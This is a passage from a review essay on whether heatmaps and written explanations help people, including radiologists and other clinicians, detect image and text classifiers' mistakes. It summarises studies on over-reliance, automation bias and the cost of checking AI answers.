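In another set of studies in *HIVE*, participants saw one photograph and four heatmaps, each for a different possible label, and picked the map for the correct label. There was no control group, but guessing would succeed 25% of the time, which gives a clear baseline. Participants also picked the map for the label they thought the model had chosen.

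| Grad-CAM maps | Found the correct label | Found the model's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, model right | 71.2% | 69.2% |
| Birds, model wrong | 26.4% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet, model right | 51.2% | 48.0% |
| ImageNet, model wrong | 30.0% | 35.6% |

The researchers suggest that maps for correct predictions may be more coherent and convincing than maps for incorrect ones. The last column points to a simpler explanation. When the model misidentified a bird, people still recognised its choice more than half the time, so the map for the chosen label evidently looked different from the others. People who always picked that map as the correct one would be right exactly when the model was. They would appear to understand its successes, although they had only worked out which label it had chosen.

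When the researchers repeated the ImageNet version with the label names shown, people using Grad-CAM did slightly worse when the model was right, scoring 49.2% instead of 51.2%. The researchers suspect that names lead people to favour maps that line up closely with the named object. A two-point difference between groups of 50 could easily be chance, but the names did not bring the improvement one might expect.

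Participants overestimated how well they had understood the explanations. On average, they rated their understanding between "fair" and "good" both before and after the task, then lowered the rating once they learned their scores. Several said they had done worse than they expected, and none said they had done better. They also valued having explanations. To switch to a model without them, they wanted accuracy to be higher by an average of 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones.

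### The same predictions with and without a map

A study with the missing group came out a year earlier. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, asked 320 online participants to accept or reject labels from an image classifier. Half of them judged ImageNet photographs and the other half judged photographs of dogs, where the classifier had to name the breed. Everyone saw the photograph, the label, the classifier's confidence score, a short definition of the label and three typical examples of it. One group saw nothing else, and each of the other four saw one additional display:

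- a Grad-CAM map;
- an Extremal Perturbation map, made by searching for the small set of pixels that gives the label its highest score;
- a map from a separate program that marks whatever object stands out in a picture, without any information about the classifier;
- the three most similar training photographs with the predicted label.

Each group had 30 to 35 people, and each person made 30 judgements. The table covers ordinary photographs, half of which the classifier had labelled correctly. It leaves out photographs the researchers had subtly altered to make the classifier fail.

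| Additional display | ImageNet: right / wrong labels accepted | d′ | c | Dogs: right / wrong labels accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% / 39.2% | 1.34 | −0.39 | 75.1% / 58.3% | 0.47 | −0.44 |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1% / 40.6% | 1.47 | −0.50 | 77.9% / 60.5% | 0.50 | −0.52 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 86.7% / 39.7% | 1.37 | −0.42 | 79.0% / 67.5% | 0.35 | −0.63 |
| Standout object | 83.8% / 39.6% | 1.25 | −0.36 | 71.2% / 53.8% | 0.46 | −0.33 |
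| Similar photographs | 89.3% / 36.7% | 1.58 | −0.45 | 79.6% / 67.0% | 0.39 | −0.63 |

People who saw no heatmap accepted 58% of the wrong dog labels. With Grad-CAM heatmaps, acceptance was only one or two percentage points higher for wrong labels and about three points higher for right ones. A study of the Grad-CAM group alone would therefore have made the maps look far more harmful than they were. Differences this small between groups of 30 are weak evidence of any effect.

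The clearest sign of harm comes from Extremal Perturbation maps on dog images. People who saw them accepted nine more of every hundred wrong labels than people without maps, and were no better at telling right labels from wrong ones. With the altered photographs included, their overall accuracy was significantly lower than that of the group without explanations (56.7% against 61.7%). Nguyen and colleagues looked at individual cases and found that the maps often highlighted a dog's whole face, which they think made wrong labels persuasive. Highlighting the whole face does not show which feature separates a malamute from an Eskimo dog, although the face is a sensible place to look for signs of a breed.

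The maps of standout objects had the opposite effect for dog images. People accepted fewer labels, both right and wrong, and their sensitivity was almost the same as without a map. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to poor maps, which covered the dog's entire body or even something irrelevant. If the mere presence of a map made people more trusting, these maps should have too. These users caught more wrong dog labels than any other group simply because they rejected more labels, so a useless map can appear to help.

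Nguyen and colleagues also weighted the ImageNet results to match how often easy and hard photographs occur in the full collection, where most are easy and correctly labelled. With this weighting, people judged 84.8% of labels correctly with the confidence score alone and up to 88.8% with a heatmap. For Grad-CAM, nearly all of the gain came from the easy, correctly labelled photographs, where people accepted 98.0% of the labels, up from 92.2%. The maps of standout objects produced part of the same gain, so the benefit did not depend on learning anything about the classifier.

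For dogs, by contrast, a rule that accepted every label with a confidence score of at least 50% was right 81.1% of the time after the same weighting. People with the score alone or with any kind of heatmap did worse. Most participants knew too little about breeds to improve on the score.

The study also offers a more direct test of whether people take a well-placed map as a sign of a right answer. For 150 correctly labelled photographs in each collection, Nguyen and colleagues compared people's accuracy with how well the map located the object. Because every label was right, people were accurate when they accepted it, so a positive correlation would mean that they accepted more readily when the map was in the right place. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation was between 0.15 and 0.22, depending on the measure. In the other cases it was between −0.12 and 0.07. Only about two people saw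 each photograph with each kind of map, so the accuracy for a single photograph is very imprecise, which would make any real correlation look weaker.

On ImageNet, people shown similar training photographs were significantly more accurate overall than people shown Grad-CAM heatmaps. A heatmap tends to highlight the main object whether the label is right or wrong. Photographs of the predicted class let people see that a bee-eater labeled as a lorikeet looks plainly different from three real lorikeets. The photographs backfired on dogs, because the wrong breed often looks almost identical to the right one.

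The choice of photographs also matters. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) compared ordinary nearest neighbours with neighbours selected by a new method. People who saw the new selection were better at telling wrong classifications from correct ones, rather than more doubtful overall. They rated misclassifications as less likely to be correct (2.49 against 2.83 on average), while their ratings of correct classifications hardly differed (4.33 against 4.35).

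### Explaining a mistake people already know about

Perhaps heatmaps are more useful when people already know the model has made a mistake. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, told online workers that a classifier had mislabelled a photograph, gave them the true label and asked them to pick from five options the wrong label it had chosen. Some workers also saw five saliency maps from three methods, including Grad-CAM. Since the workers knew the classifier was wrong, they could not over-rely on it, and the experiment tests whether maps help people understand a mistake.

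In the first experiment, workers guessed the label 73% of the time with maps and 81% without. The two conditions used different photographs, and most workers took part in both. The second, stricter experiment used the same 200 photographs in both conditions and separate groups of workers, 42 with maps and 63 without. Accuracy was again lower with maps, at 63% compared with 73% without.

Shen and Huang sorted the classifier's mistakes by probable cause. In the second experiment, maps lowered workers' accuracy most, by 18 points, for two kinds of mistake. When the object resembled the wrong label, as a dump truck resembles a pickup, accuracy was 66% with maps and 84% without. When the classifier had probably relied on the surroundings, for example by reporting a "shower curtain" in a bathroom that had none, accuracy was 41% with maps and 59% without. When the classifier had used only part of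 an object or had labeled a different object in the picture, workers did slightly better with maps, but the difference was not significant.

The task may explain part of this. The four false options were random labels from a list of about a thousand, so the label that resembled the object would usually stand out. Workers without maps could choose it, whereas those with maps had five extra pictures to interpret and might have rejected the obvious answer as a result. Shen and Huang also caution that showing several maps together may have made each less effective. Their result is good evidence that this display did not help people understand errors, but it does not show that a single map would make anyone worse at it.

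*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* found that saliency maps helped slightly in a controlled experiment with 64 people, though the task was to predict a classifier's answers rather than judge answers already given. For each of 14 new photographs, participants studied 12 similar photographs with the classifier's results, then predicted whether it would detect a cat or a horse. Half of them also saw saliency maps for the 12 examples, but nobody saw a map for the new photograph. Accuracy was 60.7% with maps and 55.1% without (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one photograph in 14.

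The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the classifier used. Among people with maps, 84% of the features listed were things a map can highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 55% among people without maps. People with maps were less likely to mention colour or the background. The researchers warn that a map may distract people from such general properties, which can also affect a classifier. Across all groups, participants expected the classifier to be right 67% of the time, but it was right for only six of the 14 photographs.

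### Answering only from the highlighted region

In all of these experiments, the classifier could produce a wrong answer with a sensible-looking map. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* describes a system, CoExVQA, whose design makes this less likely. It answers questions about scanned pages in three steps:

1. It produces a heatmap of the parts of the page that seem relevant to the question.
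2. With the help of that heatmap, it draws a rectangle where it expects to find the answer.
3. It crops the page to the rectangle, enlarges the crop and processes it afresh, and reads the answer from the crop alone.

The last step can use only what is inside the rectangle. If the rectangle misses the answer, the system can be right only by guessing, so a right answer nearly always means the rectangle was relevant. With an ordinary attention map, a right answer doesn't guarantee that the highlighted area was relevant, because information can reach the answer by other routes.

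The researchers measured how much of the true answer's location the rectangle covered. The average was 0.70 when CoExVQA was right and 0.13 when it was wrong. To see what this is worth to a user, suppose for simplicity that every rectangle covers the answer either completely or not at all. The 4,569 test questions with clearly right or clearly wrong answers would then divide roughly as follows:

| | Rectangle on the answer | Rectangle elsewhere | All |
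|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 1,380 | 588 | 1,968 |
| Wrong answers | 337 | 2,264 | 2,601 |
| Share right | 80% | 21% | 43% |

In the earlier invented example of ordinary attention maps, a relevant map justified one extra percentage point of confidence. Here it would justify 37. (Some right answers appear under "elsewhere" because the system can often read text that the rectangle partly cuts off, and because a program located the true answers by matching text, which a manual check found to be correct about 86% of the time.)

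A user does not know in advance where the true answer is, but can read what is inside the rectangle. Asked for the total on a bill, CoExVQA once answered "$1,000.00" from a rectangle that contained no readable text. In another case it found the right figure, 10,596, but read it as 10,646. The rectangle was in the right place, so a user could not detect the mistake from its position, but would notice it by comparing the answer with the highlighted number. BagNet's heatmaps are also faithful by design, but users cannot check its answers this way because a patch of feathers does not include the name of the species.

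Seventeen people, most of them students, tested the explanations. They knew that the answer came only from the rectangle. Each judged six answers, four right and two wrong, and they correctly identified 88% of the right ones and 91% of the wrong ones. That gives a d′ of about 2.5, far higher than in any of the image experiments, with almost no bias towards accepting answers. For another six questions, participants saw the explanations but not the system's answers, and tried to answer themselves. They succeeded 88% of the time when the system had been right and 15% when it had been wrong, and were much less confident in the second case.

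These results are promising but limited. All the judgements of wrong answers concern the same two documents, which may have been unusually easy. There was also no group without explanations, and some participants might have found the answer unaided because they could see the page. A fair test would show a second group the same pages and answers without the rectangle, and perhaps a third group a Grad-CAM map from an ordinary document-reading model.

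The heatmap from the first step probably contributed less than the rectangle. When the answer was right, participants rated the rectangle's quality at 6.2 out of 7 and the heatmap's relevance at 4.4. They tended to agree that the heatmap sometimes looked plausible while highlighting irrelevant regions. These ratings fit the system's design, because only the rectangle strictly limits what the system can use. Blanking out the relevant parts of the heatmap lowered the share of exactly correct answers only from 34% to 28%.

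CoExVQA's answers are easier to check, but the restriction makes them less accurate. On a standard set of document questions, CoExVQA scored 0.43 for text similarity, where 1 is perfect, while an ordinary model of the same family scored 0.77. On a larger set, the scores were 0.78 and 0.92. The ordinary model processed each page in finer detail, so the restriction may not account for the whole gap.

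The model's rectangles are informative partly because locating the answer is its weakest skill. When the researchers trained a version that was given the true locations, it scored 0.87 on the standard set, higher than the ordinary model. A system that located answers more reliably would make a larger share of its mistakes in reading them, so more of its wrong answers would come with a well-placed rectangle. The results on the larger set already suggest this. The rectangles there covered 76% of the true location on average, but only 61% of answers were exactly right. Even if the rectangles for those answers covered the true location completely, the rectangles for the remaining answers, some of which were near misses, must have covered more than a third of it on average.

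## Heatmaps shown to clinicians

Most people who judged dog-breed labels didn't know enough to catch a wrong one. Clinicians who read medical images for a living have the expertise to catch a wrong diagnosis, so they might notice one despite a sensible-looking heatmap. But scans are hard to read even for specialists, and clinicians usually see a heatmap beside a recommendation, and the recommendation alone can be persuasive.

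To find out what the heatmap contributes, researchers need to compare clinicians' readings without AI, with the AI's recommendation alone, and with the recommendation plus a heatmap. They also need heatmaps of varying quality, because one that highlights the right spot may affect clinicians differently from one that highlights the wrong spot. No clinical study includes all of these conditions, but several include some of them.

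### Wrong advice and experience

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) provides the best estimate of how AI advice affects clinicians' diagnoses without a heatmap. In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants received descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Each clinician diagnosed two patients without AI and six with it. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased.

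Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Among those who saw predictions without explanations, the standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3, a change about four times as large.

The reported gaps are much larger in experiments on mammography. Radiologists grade mammograms on the standard BI-RADS scale, and the grade determines what happens to the patient next. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with the help of a supposed AI system. Its first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

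| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures do not isolate the effect of advice. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, includes a picture of the interface with a heatmap that users could turn off. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged having no comparison with unaided reading. Some of the gap might come from the heatmap or from mammograms that were harder to grade.

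*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) reports a related experiment in which 92 radiologists graded both breasts in 15 mammograms, with wrong suggestions for eight of the 30 breasts. The radiologists chose the correct category 78% of the time when the suggestion was correct, 28% when it was wrong, and 61% when they did not click the button to see it. Wrong suggestions may therefore have lowered accuracy by about 33 percentage points and correct ones raised it by about 17, but the comparison is rough because the radiologists chose which cases to grade without help.

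AI advice can also affect where clinicians look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. On those mammograms, readers looked at the cancer less often and for less time. Some may have missed the cancer because they never properly examined the evidence that would have contradicted the AI.

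Experience seems to help, but the evidence is uneven. Dratsch's study included only five very experienced radiologists, and they still gave the wrong grade more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers, who checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in the arteries) with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the marks and only 23% with them. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Everyone read the same scans both ways, so harder cases cannot explain this pattern, but each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

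*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment with 20 radiology residents and written case descriptions, also found that more training protected people from wrong advice. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found no significant difference by experience, but more than half of their radiologists read fewer than ten mammograms a week, so the study may have included too few specialists to detect a difference.

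### What the heatmap adds

About half of the clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues saw image-based explanations along with the predictions. With the standard model, their accuracy rose by 4.4 points, compared with 2.9 for clinicians who saw only the predictions. With the biased model, it fell by 9.1 points, compared with 11.3. The difference between the two falls was not statistically significant. Its 95% interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the explanations may have prevented more than half of the drop in accuracy or made it about a quarter larger.

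The explanations should have given the clinicians good reason for doubt, because they explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. If people trust a prediction less when its heatmap highlights something irrelevant, these clinicians should have recovered more of their accuracy. Perhaps they did not understand the heatmaps, since a bright patch over a bone does not show that the model is responding to the bone's density.

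Other comparisons of AI advice with and without a map also found little difference. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with a saliency map as well. The gain from adding the map was not significant, and because the map always came last, even that small gain could have come from looking at the scan again. The review rated this study among the more reliable ones, but judged only eight studies (15.7%) to be at low risk of bias.

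In the mammography experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, one group saw only the AI's suggestions, another could also open a heatmap, and a third could open a heatmap and a chart of features such as the shape and density of a mass. The groups did not differ significantly in their errors, but with only about 13 radiologists in each, a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed. The study's 92 radiologists were split across seven groups, four of which belonged to a parallel experiment on attitudes to AI.

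A senior radiologist had drawn those heatmaps by hand, marking the area most likely to be abnormal. They were plausible but could not be faithful, since no model had produced them. They were also unlikely to expose a mistake, because the wrong suggestions were off by one or two categories on the BI-RADS scale, and a map can mark the right lump even when the grade is wrong, just as the truck map marked the right vehicle. Participants opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases where they could, but kept it open for only 13% of the time they spent on a case.

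The most encouraging result comes from a 2026 study of six breast radiologists, led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan and described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. The radiologists read the same 200 mammograms first unaided, then with an AI's recommendations, and then with Grad-CAM heatmaps as well, with at least a month between readings. The researchers had shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category without telling the radiologists. For half of the shifted cases, the radiologists saw the recommendation before deciding, and for the other half they decided first and could then revise.

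| Shifted recommendations that swayed the radiologist | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Seen before deciding | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Seen after deciding | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Heatmaps appeared to halve the influence of wrong advice, and the least experienced radiologists benefited most. When these radiologists saw the recommendation first, it swayed them in 41.7% of shifted cases without heatmaps and 20.0% with heatmaps.

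There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, the heatmaps always came in the third reading, after the radiologists had seen every mammogram twice and worked with a system that was often wrong. They might have become more sceptical without any heatmap. Second, the researchers created the mistakes by changing the displayed category. Grad-CAM works from the model, so the maps may still have reflected its original assessment, and a radiologist could have used them to recover the better answer. When a model makes a genuine mistake, its map comes from the same faulty computation and might not help in this way.

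The size of the effect is also uncertain. Based on the counts for recommendations seen first, heatmaps cut the odds of being swayed by about 62% (an odds ratio of about 0.38). The researchers' statistical model, which adjusts for other differences, gives a cut of 44% (an odds ratio of 0.56). Both effects are large, but six people at a single hospital are too few to show how radiologists in general would respond.

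In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists assessed 912 images without heatmaps and then again with them, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. Nobody made a second assessment without heatmaps, so a second look could account for some of the gain. The brightest point of the map fell on the tumour 91% of the time. Such a map is useful for locating the tumour, but this does not show that it helps a clinician catch the AI's mistakes.

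### A heatmap before the diagnosis

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers the heatmap before they knew what the AI had concluded, which makes it possible to see the heatmap's effect without the advice. Radiographers take X-rays and in some cases report on them. The AI had done well in laboratory tests, but it was right on only 12 of the study's 21 examinations, which were X-rays of arms and hands from an Australian hospital.

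Each participant received three randomly chosen examinations. For every image, they decided whether it showed disease or injury, saw a Grad-CAM heatmap and decided again. After the last image, they saw the AI's diagnosis of the whole examination and its confidence as a percentage, then made a final decision. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions at each stage.

| Participants | AI's diagnosis | Unaided | After the heatmap | After the diagnosis |
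|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Right | 49.2 | 49.2 | 62.6 |
| All | Wrong | 62.3 | 58.8 | 57.5 |
| Students | Right | 44.3 | 40.8 | 57.3 |
| Students | Wrong | 59.0 | 53.3 | 49.4 |
| Qualified | Right | 50.5 | 52.6 | 65.2 |
| Qualified | Wrong | 68.6 | 65.5 | 64.3 |

When the AI was right, the heatmap did not improve overall accuracy, and all of the improvement came at the diagnosis stage. When the AI was wrong, most of the decline in accuracy occurred at the heatmap stage. Rainey and colleagues do not report that decline as significant, and it is based on about nine examinations.

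The heatmap did significantly reduce accuracy on examinations that showed disease or injury, from 65.85% to 57.62%. Accuracy then rose to 72.35% after the diagnosis. These figures are simple averages of the student and qualified groups. The paper's figures for all participants together show a smaller fall, from 62.7% to 58.5%. Most of the fall was among students, whose accuracy dropped from 63.3% to 50.7%, while that of qualified radiographers dropped from 68.4% to 64.5%. Students also said more often that the heatmap had changed their minds (23.5% of responses, against 14.3%). Accuracy may have fallen because people took a map with no bright area over a fracture as a sign that nothing was there.

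This experiment is a poor test of expertise, though, because participants could hardly do the task. Before seeing any output from the AI, students reported a problem in 63% of the examinations that had one and 60% of those that did not. Qualified radiographers did so in 68% and 51%. Viewing conditions were probably part of the reason. Rainey and colleagues collected the data online in 2021, and 43% of participants used a mobile phone, while only 3% used the kind of workstation clinicians normally use to read X-rays. Participants may therefore have been easier to sway than they would be at work.

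No group looked at the images a second time without a heatmap, so second thoughts may explain some of the changes. The final decision also concerned a whole examination instead of a single image, so people had new information besides the diagnosis.

### Where the heatmap points

Opposite reactions to good and poor maps can cancel out in the average, as may have happened in the dump truck experiment. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) found something like this among 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged four blocks of 20 X-rays, and each X-ray came with an AI's suggestion, such as "pneumonia". One block had no explanations, one had Grad-CAM maps, one had short written explanations and one had both. Participants believed that each block used a different AI, but all the suggestions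 came from the same image classifier, and 70% of them were correct.

Three experienced radiologists rated how much clinically correct information each explanation contained, on a scale from 1 to 7. For a heatmap, this is largely a matter of whether it highlights the right places. The rating measures neither faithfulness nor plausibility, but a map with a high rating is likely to look sensible to a doctor. Kayser and colleagues give an example of each combination of advice and explanation:

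| | Explanation rated low | Explanation rated high |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | Aspiration (inhaled material in the lungs): people were less accurate than without an explanation | Pneumonia: people were highly accurate |
| **AI wrong** | Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue): people caught the mistake more often | Bleeding in the lungs: people were misled into agreeing |

Across all X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four blocks. But when a good map accompanied wrong advice, or a poor map accompanied correct advice, people were 4.9 percentage points less accurate than without an explanation. When the quality of the map matched the quality of the advice, maps on their own improved accuracy by at most about two points, judging by the differences the paper reports.

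This is the best clinical evidence that people treat a sensible-looking map as a sign of a right answer. It could also explain why the other studies disagree, since the same kind of heatmap could help, harm or make no difference depending on how often its quality matches the quality of the advice. Kayser and colleagues chose their X-rays to cover the whole range of ratings evenly, so their results do not show how often mismatches occur in hospitals.

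The researchers also did not show different maps for the same X-ray and the same advice. X-rays with highly rated maps might therefore differ from the others in other ways, such as having clearer signs of disease. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing the maps with advice alone on X-rays whose explanations had similar ratings. A stricter test would change only the map.

In visual question answering, maps tend to be about equally relevant for right and wrong answers. In this study, however, explanations for wrong suggestions generally contained much less correct information than explanations for correct ones. Doctors who knew enough to judge an explanation could therefore benefit from examining it critically.

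Written explanations were more persuasive than heatmaps. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only text were 6.2 points less accurate than people who saw only maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than people who saw both. When the advice was wrong but the text was comparatively good, people were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than if they had no explanation. When the advice was correct but the explanation was poor, accuracy was 6.6 points higher with text than with maps. People who read the text seemed more inclined to accept the AI's advice.

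Participants' preferences poorly predicted what helped them. On average, they ranked the AI with written explanations first and the one with maps last, slightly behind the one with no explanations. They also thought the AI with maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. That low opinion may have protected them by giving them less reason to defer to the AI.

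The combination of text and map worked best when the explanation and the advice matched in quality. Its reported advantage over no explanation is 4.3 points in one part of the paper and 6.3 in another. The combination also took the longest, at 43 seconds per X-ray compared with 36 without explanations, and some of the benefit might come from the extra time. But text alone took almost as long and brought no such benefit, so the extra time cannot account for all of it.

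Even an expert who examines the highlighted area closely may be unable to tell that the AI is wrong. Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022), in *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, asked 36 radiologists to describe the areas that had most influenced an AI's judgements of 20 lung scans. To map these areas, the researchers covered small blocks of each scan in turn and recorded how much the AI's estimate of cancer changed. The AI had mistaken three of the ten harmless cases for cancer.

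Most of the radiologists described the highlighted areas in those three cases as nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. They also used terms associated with cancer, such as "spiculated" (having a spiky outline), more often than for harmless cases that the AI had classified correctly. The highlighted areas looked suspicious to the radiologists too, so seeing these areas gave them no reason to reject the false alarms.

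They agreed on a basic label for what they saw, such as "vessel" or "nodule", in only five of the 41 areas. Gandomkar and colleagues did not ask for diagnoses or include a group without maps, so the study cannot show whether the maps made anyone more likely to accept a false alarm. It does show that two clinicians may not read a heatmap the same way unless it is labelled.

### Tools in clinical use

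There is much less evidence from real clinical work, and little of it concerns heatmaps. In *Healthy skepticism in AI*, Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026) describe their observations of tools they helped build. Clinicians trusted the predictions of one treatment-planning system unconditionally, even when its developers knew that some were wrong. Physicians also trusted a tool for outlining the colon on scans, and were probably unaware that its developers had tested it on images from only three machines.

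As an explanation, the treatment-planning system showed a gallery of the most similar earlier patients. The specialists who had helped build the system liked the gallery, but other users didn't use it or see its value. If clinicians ignored heatmaps in the same way, the heatmaps would neither mislead nor warn them. These observations are anecdotes from an opinion article, which gives no count of how many clinicians behaved this way and has no comparison group.

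Large trials show that AI can help in practice despite the errors seen in experiments. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to mammography screening with or without AI support. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and AI reduced their reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI. The trial compared entire screening workflows, so it cannot show whether any visual display contributed to the benefit or led radiologists to accept particular mistakes.

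Sánchez found that the evidence of harm came from smaller or weaker studies. In one of them, doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. The doctors may have lost some skill, but because the study compared two periods, other changes at the clinics could also explain the drop. If clinicians do lose skill, they would become less able to judge whether a heatmap makes sense.

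The experiments also showed clinicians far more AI mistakes than they would see at work. The AI was wrong in 30% of cases in Kayser's study and 43% in Rainey's, and AuntMinnieEurope notes that the 30% in Pesapane's study is far above the error rate of a deployed system. Falling trust ratings in Rainey's study suggest that frequent errors can make people wary within an hour. On a scale from 0 to 5, the ratings dropped by 0.7 for both students and qualified radiographers. In screening, a missed cancer may not be discovered for months or years, so a radiologist could see thousands of sensible-looking heatmaps before learning that one had accompanied a mistake.

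## Written reasons and highlighted words compared with heatmaps

Clinicians in Kayser's study agreed with wrong advice more often when it came with a written explanation than when it came with a heatmap. Misplaced trust may therefore be a problem with explanations in general.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested this with text. Some online workers judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative. Others answered 20 logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions right. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence, and some groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was usually coloured highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI,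 the nearest thing in text to a heatmap. For logic questions, it was one or two sentences of reasons written by a person.

On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, compared with 89% for people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score. With highlights added, the figure was 88%. No explanation significantly improved accuracy beyond showing the confidence score in any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as one would expect if explanations mainly make people more likely to accept the AI's answer.

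Book reviews were an exception, with highlights raising accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on the reviews without help, and 30% of participants who described their approach said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% on the logic questions. An explanation may be less persuasive when the reader can already see the error. But all participants on a task saw the same items, and the AI was wrong on only eight of the 50 reviews and seven of the 20 logic questions, so a few unusual items could account for the difference.

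The researchers also tried to make the explanations less one-sided. Some workers also saw the evidence for the AI's second choice, either every time or only when the AI's confidence was low. Others saw highlights chosen by a person. None of these changes significantly improved accuracy, but on beer reviews, 70% of workers who saw the human highlights found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

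Earlier studies often found that explanations improved decisions. Bansal and colleagues point out that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people. In one study, people detected fake hotel reviews 51% of the time on their own and 75% with an AI that was right 87% of the time. With such an AI, people become more accurate just by accepting its advice more often.

### Text and highlights side by side

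In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared written reasons with highlighted words. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, for example by crediting effort rather than ability. The language model GPT-4 supplied verdicts, 80% of which were right. The table shows how often people were wrong on the items GPT-4 got wrong.

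| Display | Tutors | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Verdict only | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 65.4% | 79.2% |
| Verdict and written reasons | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| Verdict, highlighted words and written reasons | 71.8% | 83.9% |

Written reasons significantly increased over-reliance, but highlighting did not. The verdict alone added 14 to 22 percentage points to the error rate, and written reasons added another 4 to 9.

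Neither kind of explanation significantly changed overall accuracy, because written reasons also made people less likely to reject correct verdicts. People spent six or seven seconds on an item with the verdict alone and ten to 13 with an explanation, so they evidently gave the explanations some attention, but the extra time did not help them catch mistakes. Each person saw only four wrong verdicts with each display, so the figures for individual displays are imprecise.

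### When checking is cheaper than solving

Perhaps these explanations failed because they did not make the answers easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the risk of accepting it unchecked. Reading and judging a two-sentence explanation of a logic question takes nearly as much work as answering the question.

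An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose an AI that solves mazes is wrong a fifth of the time, and that avoiding a mistake is worth 300 seconds of effort to the user. Accepting an answer unchecked then costs 0.2 × 300 = 60 seconds on average. For someone who uses the explanation,

cost of checking = time to check the explanation + 0.2 × time to solve the maze

because a user who finds a mistake still has to solve the maze. Suppose solving takes 10 seconds for a small maze and 120 for a large one. Checking a path drawn on the maze takes 8 seconds for the small maze and 15 for the large one, while checking written directions through the large maze takes 50.

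| Maze and explanation | Accept unchecked | Solve alone | Check the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, drawn path | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Large, no explanation | 60 | 120 | – |
| Large, drawn path | 60 | 120 | 39 |
| Large, written directions | 60 | 120 | 74 |

Users have no reason to accept an unchecked answer in the small maze, with or without an explanation. In the large maze, accepting the answer without checking it takes the least effort unless the user has a drawn path.

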